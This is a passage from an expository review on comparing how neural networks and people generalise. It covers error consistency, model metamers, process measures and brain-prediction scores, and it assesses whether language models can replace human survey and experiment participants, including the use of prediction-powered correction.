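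A third condition is that the network has limits similar to people's. Centaur, for instance, does not share the limits of human memory. Support for this condition comes mostly from reasoning about individual cases, whereas researchers have tested the effects of cues and training examples by changing them directly.

None of this yet lets us predict on which tasks people and networks will agree. Most of the experiments compare networks with an ideal classifier or an intended rule, not with people. Researchers also picked many of the seven cases because they suspected a difference, so the cases can't show how common such differences are. Finding out would require choosing a range of tasks in advance, predicting from the inputs and training data where people and networks will differ, and then testing both, which no study seems to have done.

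## Tests that show whether a model generalises as people do

For a single task and a single model, a researcher can test for a difference from people directly, in six steps:

1. Write down the intended rule and the rival rules that would also fit the training data.
2. Find inputs on which these rules give different answers.
3. Give those inputs to people and to the model under conditions that are as similar as possible.
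4. Measure how far people agree with each other.
5. Compare which inputs people and the model get wrong, as well as how many.
6. Examine the steps that lead to an answer, or the network's internal computation.

### Inputs on which the rules disagree

Placing a star in the corner where moons usually appear tests whether a network classifies by shape or position. Cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, test whether it uses shape or texture. These tests can only separate rules that someone has thought of. The cat picture would not have revealed the invisible patterns that networks also use, and KataGo's trouble with loops was discovered using an opponent trained to find weaknesses. The inductive bias probe can be used without a rival rule, but researchers still have to guess which facts make up the state.

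A computer search can find inputs on which rival rules give different answers, even when nobody can write the rules down. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) did this for pairs of networks that classify handwritten digits. It generated images that the two networks confidently labelled as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7, then asked people how likely each digit was. Good networks give nearly the same answers on ordinary digits, so those digits can't show which network is closer to human judgement. On a controversial image, at least one network must disagree with people. If people see a 3, that counts against the network that answered 7, and if they see no digit, that counts against both.

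The researchers also did this with small photographs of objects. In both tasks, the network that best predicted people's judgements had learned what the images tend to look like, as well as how to label them. No network fully explained the judgements. The method can miss any departure from human vision that both networks share, because it searches only for images on which they differ.

### Giving people and the model the same chance

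A difference in answers may come from the test conditions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often compare networks with an idealised person. They call networks data-hungry, for example, without counting how many different views of a cup a child gets by turning it over. Firestone, whose distinction between performance and competence came up earlier, makes similar objections. Together they suggest some rules for designing a comparison:

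- Test people on the same items instead of assuming how they would answer. People averaged only 76 per cent on the HANS sentences.
- Use the same instructions, answer options and input format for both.
- Match the limits on each side. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so a researcher could blur the network's input, or give people more time to look.
- Record how much practice each side has had with this kind of input.
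- If either side fails, remove the suspected obstacle and test again.

Testing models and people under identical conditions can still be unfair. When reasoning models received grid puzzles as pictures, as people do, they often failed because they misjudged the size of the grid. A researcher may have to present a task in the form that suits each solver, which makes the comparison less direct. Matching the conditions also can't remove the years of experience that an adult brings to any experiment.

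### Comparing errors as well as scores

Two solvers with the same score may fail on different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa (κ) applied to right and wrong answers:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two solvers' accuracies. Two solvers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose solver A gets 90 of 100 images right and solver B gets 80 right:

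| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only A right | 18 | 15 |
| Only B right | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |
| **Agreement** | **74** | **80** |

An agreement of 80 per cent is only 6 points above the 74 per cent expected by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A kappa of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that both solvers fail on exactly the same items.

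People do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the kappa between people is the standard for judging a model's. Geirhos and colleagues calculated it for the 1,280 repainted images from the cue-conflict study. CORnet-S is a network with feedback loops that its designers modelled on the primate visual system.

| Pair | Average kappa on repainted images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
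| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The two networks made very similar errors despite their different designs, and neither network's errors were much like people's. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

Some of the gap may come from accuracy, because people were more accurate than the networks on these images, and unequal accuracy limits kappa. In the example with A and B, even if B failed on every image that A failed on, they would agree on only 90 images, and kappa could not exceed about 0.62. If one solver makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is always 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two solvers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy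 from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their agreement.

Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the trials with replacement and recalculating kappa. With 400 trials, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and networks in an influential earlier comparison. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver and an accuracy of around 75 per cent. When they reanalysed the earlier comparison, which covered 52 networks, people still agreed with each other more than with any network, but many of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable.

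A high kappa can mislead as well. Kappa ignores which wrong answer a solver gives, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a truck count as the same error. Two solvers may also fail on the same images because those images contain too little information. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can work through a list in different ways and always produce the same result. Similar errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one. Asking solvers to state their rules, as in the grid puzzle study, can sometimes distinguish strategies that kappa can't.

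### Where current vision models stand

Vision models have become much more accurate on unusual images since 2020. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six new distortions because the large collections of web images now used for training already contain blur and noise. One distortion rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The study compared 58 models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three.

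Kappa between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike. That is plausible, but a kappa of 0.4 is not necessarily low, since two people reached only 0.33 on repainted images. Agreement between models and people should be compared with agreement between people on the same distorted images. Kappa would also be limited where a model is far more accurate than people, even if both used similar cues.

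*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including several recent commercial ones. One of its tasks used 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already classified for the cue-conflict study. The table gives some of the results.

| Solver | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
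| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Newer models were not always closer to people, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. The test used 80 images, far fewer than the recommended 1,000, so much of the difference between individual models could be chance. ResNet-50 and CLIP also had help that the people did not, because the researchers used a separate set of silhouettes to fit the step that turned the models' activations into answers.

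Agreement with people on one task is weak evidence of agreement on another. Athreya and Malladi also showed the models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, which matched people most closely on silhouettes, made people's most common choice only 40.4 per cent of the time, and always picking the same position would have scored 39 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 56.2 per cent. By comparison, people's most common choice stayed the same 86.3 per cent of the time when researchers repeated the test.

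People also do better than models on some visual tasks. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) compares how well people and vision-language models judge the look of materials. People did better on all four tasks that involved matching materials. On the fifth task, which gave no reference to match, most of the larger models did as well as people or better. The larger models' judgements also tended to agree more with people's.

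### Images that a network treats as the same

The tests so far start with a person's answer to an image. Another approach is to find which differences between images a network ignores, then check whether people ignore them too. Suppose a layer kept only the total brightness of two pixels. It would give the same output for brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6 as for 0.5 and 0.3, because both pairs add up to 0.8, and no later layer could recover the difference.

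Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response. For example, two different mixtures of light can look the same colour to the human eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until the layer's activations closely matched those for the photograph. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of images and the network gave both images the same label.

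People sorted the metamers into 16 categories and did not have to find each one identical to its original image. The networks were trained only to name objects, and a person can notice differences that don't affect an object's name. If a network discarded only the information that people ignore when they recognise a dog, its metamers of a dog should still look like dogs.

People easily recognised metamers from early layers. They did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets, and with networks that had learned without labels. It also happened with networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

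Training against texture bias did not make the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet with versions trained on the stylised images that had made ResNet-50 favour shape in the cue-conflict test. A network can therefore look more humanlike on a test of shape against texture while still ignoring differences that matter to people.

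Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label images correctly despite small changes designed to fool it, made metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from the networks' late layers were harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers, so measuring resistance to attack cannot replace this test.

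The metamers that people could recognise tended to be recognisable to other networks too. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that the task does not require it to ignore and that other networks do not ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with metamers generated for several networks at once, which were easier to recognise, although the approach did not work for groups of transformers.

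Metamers cover only part of what a network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from the original while keeping the network's response the same. The images it found were much further from the original than metamers were. Metamers also reveal only differences that people notice and the network ignores, so a researcher also needs adversarial perturbations, which reveal differences that change the network's answer but not a person's. Generating metamers by this method requires access to a network's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

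### Comparing how people and models reach an answer

Psychologists have long used the order and timing of people's choices to infer how people make them. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 97 people and three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 30 short tasks of at most ten trials each. The models saw screenshots of the web pages that people used and replied with instructions for where to click.

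In one task, participants repeatedly draw from four decks of cards that pay out differently. The score is the money won, and the process measures include how often a participant stays with a deck after a win, switches after a loss or repeats the previous choice. In another task, participants click every square that contains a certain object, as on websites that check for bots. People and models scored about the same but clicked the squares in different orders.

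The researchers then trained a program to tell people from models. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen model run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Tasks | AUC from scores alone | AUC from process measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 on which people and models scored alike | 0.55 | 0.88 |
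| 17 on which their scores differed | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The comparison somewhat favours the process measures, because the program got several of them per task but only one score. Some of these measures, such as how well a participant remembers the first and last digits in a list, record accuracy under different conditions, so they describe a generalisation profile rather than the steps behind an answer. Some differences in clicking may also come from the software that carried out the models' instructions. The result is good evidence that equal scores can come from different behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the models think.

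Three of the tasks could be written as text, so the researchers could also test Centaur, the model trained on human choices. They measured how much its behaviour differed from people's with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people stay with a winning deck 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model that stays 80 per cent of the time has a d of 1.

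| Model | Average distance from people | Sessions classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 20% or less |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 20% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 20% or less |

Centaur was much closer to people than the general models, but the program still identified it as a machine in more than half of its sessions. The sessions were too short to show whether its choices drift away from people's over a longer experiment, as Namazova and colleagues found. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that may have a commercial interest in such differences, so an independent replication would be useful.

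Process measures can miss differences in computation that do not affect behaviour. Mechanistic analysis can find some of these, as the studies of addition showed. But nobody has a comparable account of how a person adds 36 and 59, so the analysis can usually show only whether a network follows the intended rule, not whether people compute the answer the same way.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also compare a network's internal processing with the brain's by fitting a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activations, as Centaur's developers did. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks vision networks partly by how accurate such formulas are.

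Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a high score does not show that a network sees as people do, because many cues occur together in ordinary photographs. Suppose a brain cell responds to the outline of a cat, while a network responds to its fur. The network could still predict the cell's activity very well, because the outline and the fur nearly always appear together. An image of a cat with elephant skin would separate the two. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to run controlled experiments that change one cue at a time, and to check networks against what psychologists already know about vision.

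In their reply to commentators, Bowers and colleagues report wide agreement that psychology should help improve these models and that deep networks will help explain vision. The remaining disagreement is about what the models are for and how to judge their match with people. Brain-prediction scores have some use, because a network that predicts a brain region poorly is probably missing information that the region carries, but a good score is much harder to interpret.

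The other tests support the criticism. CORnet-S was ahead of other networks on Brain-Score when Geirhos and colleagues found its errors were no more humanlike than ResNet-50's. People could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of the first five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested, although these included the networks ranked first, second and fourth at predicting brain responses. Bowers' objection suggests that a better test would be to fit the formula on ordinary photographs and then check whether it still predicts the brain's responses to images that separate the cues.

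### Training a model to match people

If a test reveals a gap between a model and people, developers can try to close it by training on the test. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They first adjusted one network to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. They then used it to generate humanlike choices for a much larger set of pictures, and trained other vision networks on those choices.

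The training made similarity between the networks' internal representations of images follow broad categories, such as animals, more closely. The networks also matched people's choices and uncertainty better on new similarity tests, including choices between broad categories and between closely related objects. They learned new tasks more easily and coped better with out-of-distribution images. However, agreeing with people about which objects are similar does not show that the networks recognise those objects by the same cues. Tests of metamers and error consistency could check that separately.

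Rmus and colleagues found that such gains can be narrow. They fine-tuned language models of five sizes, either to predict people's individual choices alone or to predict them and also match average process measures, such as how often people stay with a winning deck. The table shows how often the program classified the models' sessions as human.

| Tested on | Trained on choices | Trained on process measures too |
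|---|---|---|
| Same task, same measures | 42% | 66% |
| Same task, measures left out of training | 34% | 39% |
| Different task | 17% | 20% |

Training on the process measures raised the rate by 24 points on those measures, but by only 5 points on other measures of the same task and 3 points on a different task. Researchers testing such a model should therefore use measures that its developers did not train it on, and preferably a different task as well.

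## Checking a language model before it stands in for human participants

Researchers who use a language model in place of participants usually give it a description of a person, the material a participant would see and a question to answer. They call a set of such answers a silicon sample. A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on one real person, whose earlier survey answers or interview go into the prompt. Most of this work uses general-purpose models rather than models like Centaur, which are trained on human choices.

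### The case for simulated participants

Simulated participants are cheap. An essay in Nautilus cites a study in which they cost $2,125 for exploratory research, compared with an estimated $375,000 for human participants.

Dillion and colleagues made an influential case in 2023 for using language models in place of human participants. They found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They simulated participants in each condition and compared the average answers to predict the experiments' effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. *Nature* published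 a later version of the study in 2026.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews many other comparisons. In one, Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,000 people from long interviews and reported that the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. The figure is therefore a ratio, not the share of answers the twins got right. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a twin that matches 68 per cent scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 85 per cent.

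In the largest replication in the review, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation shows whether large effects in people go with large predicted effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. Hullman and colleagues note that the models overestimated effects in both large studies.

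In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the moral ratings more rigorously. They took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few words, or even a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

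| Change in the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

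The new wording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones.

The original correlations were less impressive than they look. People rated 16 of the 30 original acts as clearly good and the other 14 as clearly bad. Based on the published averages, a rule that gave every good act one rating and every bad act another would have a correlation of 0.99 with people. The reworded scenarios have fewer extreme ratings, which makes a high correlation harder to reach, so some of the drop would probably occur even for a good model. The sizes of the shifts in ratings are therefore better evidence than the correlations, and they show that these models mostly failed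 to respond to changes that mattered to people. However, all four models date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the reworded scenarios are odd.

Models can also match people's judgements but base them on different things. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) collected ratings of people's motives and moral character. The models broadly reproduced some patterns in the character ratings, but in four of the five models, ratings of competitiveness were less closely related to ratings of character than they were for people. Such a model would mislead a researcher studying how motives affect moral judgement.

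### A simple game with an unfamiliar pattern of answers

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 does best by asking for 19, which earns 39. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 does best by asking for 18. The choice therefore shows roughly how many steps ahead a player has reasoned.

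Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models and compared the choices with those of 108 people in the original experiment. People typically chose 17, three steps down from 20. All the more advanced models tended to choose 20 or 19, except GPT-3.5, which spread its choices more widely than people did. Every model's distribution differed significantly from the human one. With 1,000 runs per model, significance alone could reflect a small difference, but the typical choices differed by two or three steps.

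A second comparison showed that some models did not respond to rule changes as people did. In one version, asking for 20 also earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. People then chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. Another version removed most of the risk of choosing a low number. People played much as before, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their choices markedly.

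Changes that should not matter affected the models. For example, GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English. Adding the demographic details of 143 real people to the prompts did not make the answers more varied or more human. Centaur did not match people either. Only a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on the original participants' choices and reasons produced a distribution they could not distinguish from the human one. They compared it with the same data they had trained it on, so this does not show that it would match people in a new game.

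Memorisation may explain why models had looked more human in famous experiments. Gao and colleagues asked the models to write out the instructions for the beauty contest, a classic game that measures the same kind of reasoning, and they succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time. They almost always failed when asked for the instructions to the 11–20 game. If a model can recite a game's instructions, that is a good reason to test it on a less familiar game, though failing to recite them doesn't prove that the model never saw them.

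### Opinion polls without respondents

The best recent test of simulated survey answers is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to create digital twins of people who had taken three of its American surveys early that year, with samples of about 3,400 to 6,700 people. Because each twin corresponded to a real respondent, differences in who took part can't explain the errors in the twins' answers.

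The twins' results differed from people's by 12 percentage points on average across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of them.

| Statement | People who agreed | Twins who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers may wear face coverings | 38% | 17% |
| Approve of how Trump is doing his job | 34% | 46% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

The errors were larger within groups than in the whole sample, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when groups are combined. They averaged 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats and 12.4 overall. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers almost universal.

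Errors that cancel in an average can still distort a comparison. If a model overstates support by 5 points in one party and understates it by 5 in another party of the same size, the overall figure is right but the gap between the parties is wrong by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate gave badly biased results in a later analysis. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

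Switching models may only move the errors to other questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions from the January survey on which GPT-5.1 or Claude had an average error of 5 points or less, and the two models did well on different ones. The list includes the question about face coverings, which Claude missed by 21 points, so GPT-5.1's average error on it must have been 5 points or less.

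Training that makes language models more useful can also make them worse at predicting people's behavior. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study of about 26 million responses in the Psych-201 dataset. Base models, trained only to predict text, predicted people's answers better than versions trained further to follow instructions or reason, and the gap grew with each generation of models. Researchers should therefore also test a base model, if one is available, before choosing an assistant model to stand in for participants.

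### Correcting the model with a human sample

A researcher can measure a model's error on a few people and then correct its average for many. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this and proved when it gives valid confidence intervals. For an average, the corrected estimate is

model's mean over all cases + mean of (human answer − model answer) in the checked cases

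Suppose a pollster has profiles of a large panel and wants to know what share supports a policy. The model predicts the answers of 10,000 members, and 62 per cent of them are yes. The pollster also puts the question to 200 other members, chosen at random, and has the model predict their answers. Of these 200, 50 per cent say yes, while the model predicts 60 per cent. The corrected estimate is

0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

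The model's own result would look very precise. With 10,000 predictions, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.61 to 0.63. Adding more predictions narrows the interval but does not reduce the model's bias.

### When the correction is worth making

The corrected estimate is useful only if it is more precise than the average of the 200 human answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of each estimate, where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets, n is the number of checked people and N is the number of other cases:

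people alone: σ²(human) / n

corrected: σ²(model − human) / n + σ²(model) / N

When N is large, the last term is almost zero, and the correction helps if the differences between the model and people vary less than people's answers do. The correction removes any constant error, so a model that was always exactly 0.10 too high would be very useful. A model that was right on average might still be useless if its individual errors were unpredictable.

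In the example, the variance of the human answers is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If the model gets the answer wrong for a share d of the 200 people, the variance of the differences is d − 0.01, where 0.01 is the square of the average difference.

| Individual answers the model gets wrong | 95% interval around the estimate | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, 200 people alone | ±0.069 | 200 |
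| 10% | ±0.043 | 528 |
| 20% | ±0.061 | 257 |
| 30% | ±0.075 | 170 |
| 50% | ±0.097 | 101 |

The break-even point is about 25.5 per cent. Above it, this correction makes the estimate less precise than using the 200 people alone. The averages of 0.50 and 0.60 are the same in every row with a model, so the pollster has to compare answers person by person to tell whether the model helps.

A later refinement multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ:

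human mean − λ × (model's mean in the checked cases − model's mean over all cases)

With λ = 1, this gives 0.50 − (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.52, as before. With λ = 0, the model's answers have no effect and the result is 0.50. Choosing λ to minimise the variance makes the result at least as precise as the human answers alone, provided the samples are large.

The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. Better models might increase these gains, but people change their answers from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them.

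### A new population or a new question

The correction measures the model's error on one question in one population, and its guarantee does not cover other questions or populations. Suppose a model overstates support by 20 points among young people and is accurate among older people. In a sample split equally between the two, the correction is −10 points. Applying that correction to a population of only young people would leave the estimate 10 points too high. If the new population has a different but known mix of groups, researchers can reweight the checked sample, but only if it includes people from every group that matters.

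The Pew results show that a correction that fixes the estimate for one question can worsen the estimate for another. The twins overstated approval of Trump by 12 points, so subtracting 12 would correct that estimate. Subtracting 12 from their 17 per cent for face coverings would give 5 per cent, when the human figure was 38, increasing the error from 21 points to 33.

The method also requires that the model did not learn from the checked answers. A researcher who tries twenty prompts on the 200 people and keeps the one that fits best will underestimate the error in the other 10,000 cases. Choosing a prompt requires a different human sample from the one used for the correction. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that this method gave valid intervals, while an earlier method from 2020 did so only under very strong assumptions.

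### Why one success is a poor guide to the next

When there are no human answers to a new question, people tend to judge a model by how it did on similar questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

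People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. A version of BERT trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates. It predicted changes more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

Some of these inferences would be sensible about a person but were wrong about a model. Llama-2 70B worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed a basic arithmetic question. It correctly tracked one footballer through a series of position swaps but failed a very similar problem about another player.

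A more capable model can be less reliable in use if users overestimate what it can do. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees model A's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user assumes that model B can do all three and gives it ten questions of each kind. Model B gets 20 of the 30 right.

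The researchers then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first when false confidence and missed successes counted equally, as they would for someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It came last for a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure. Scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and relied on beliefs that BERT had predicted for 500 pairs of questions, so the exact order is uncertain. There is stronger evidence for the general problem, because the survey includes real cases in which a right answer raised people's confidence in a question the model then got wrong.

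The study used questions with correct answers, not simulations of human behaviour. But a psychologist makes the same kind of inference when they see a model reproduce one human effect and expect it to reproduce a similar one, and the rewording experiment shows how that inference can fail.

### What to check for a pilot study

A wrong prediction is less serious in a pilot study, because the pilot only prepares for research on people. Simulated participants can help find confusing instructions, broken response options and ambiguous questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), for example, examines the models' written reasoning to see whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question as intended. A problem found this way is worth fixing, but finding none doesn't show that the question is clear, since a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer.

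A significant effect in a simulation is a poor basis for choosing what to study. Suppose 20 of 100 possible experiments would work on people. At the highest rates Cui and colleagues found, the simulations would flag about 16 of those 20, but also about 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the flagged experiments would work, about the same share as if the researcher had picked at random. The two rates may come from different models, and some of the non-significant effects may be real, but the calculation shows why researchers need to check false positives as well as successes.

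Ranking designs by predicted effect may work better. Researchers should also test some low-ranked designs on people to see what the model misses. This would partly address the worry in the Nautilus essay that simulated pilots will steer research towards what models can already predict. Predicted effects tend to be too large, so researchers should not use them to decide how many people to recruit. If the real effect is half the predicted size, the study needs about four times as many participants as the prediction implies.

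### What to check for an estimate of a population value

To check a model's estimate of a poll result or an average rating, researchers need human answers to the same question, from a random sample of the same population, at about the same time. They should compare the model with each person, not just with the average, and report the corrected estimate beside the estimate from people alone. If the two estimates have almost equally wide uncertainty intervals, the model has added little. An estimate for a subgroup requires comparing the model with enough people in that subgroup. To study how much people vary, researchers have to compare the whole distribution of answers, because a corrected average doesn't measure the spread.

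### What to check before replacing participants

Replacing participants altogether requires the strongest evidence, because there will be no human answers to reveal an error. Hullman and colleagues require that the model has not seen the relevant experiments in training, and that its errors do not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The first condition is hard to verify for commercial models, because their developers rarely publish the training data. Checking the second requires collecting human answers to the same question, which the researcher was trying to avoid.

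A more practical option is to define a limited set of experiments in advance, such as every combination of three payoffs and four group sizes in an economic game. The researcher runs a random selection on people, then uses some of the results to choose a prompt and the rest to measure the model's accuracy. This gives a fair estimate of the model's average error across the whole set, including the combinations nobody ran, although the model can be badly wrong about any one of them. The check should include changes that affect people's choices and changes that don't. If the model is to play whole sessions, it should make every choice itself during the check. Experiments outside the set need a new human sample.
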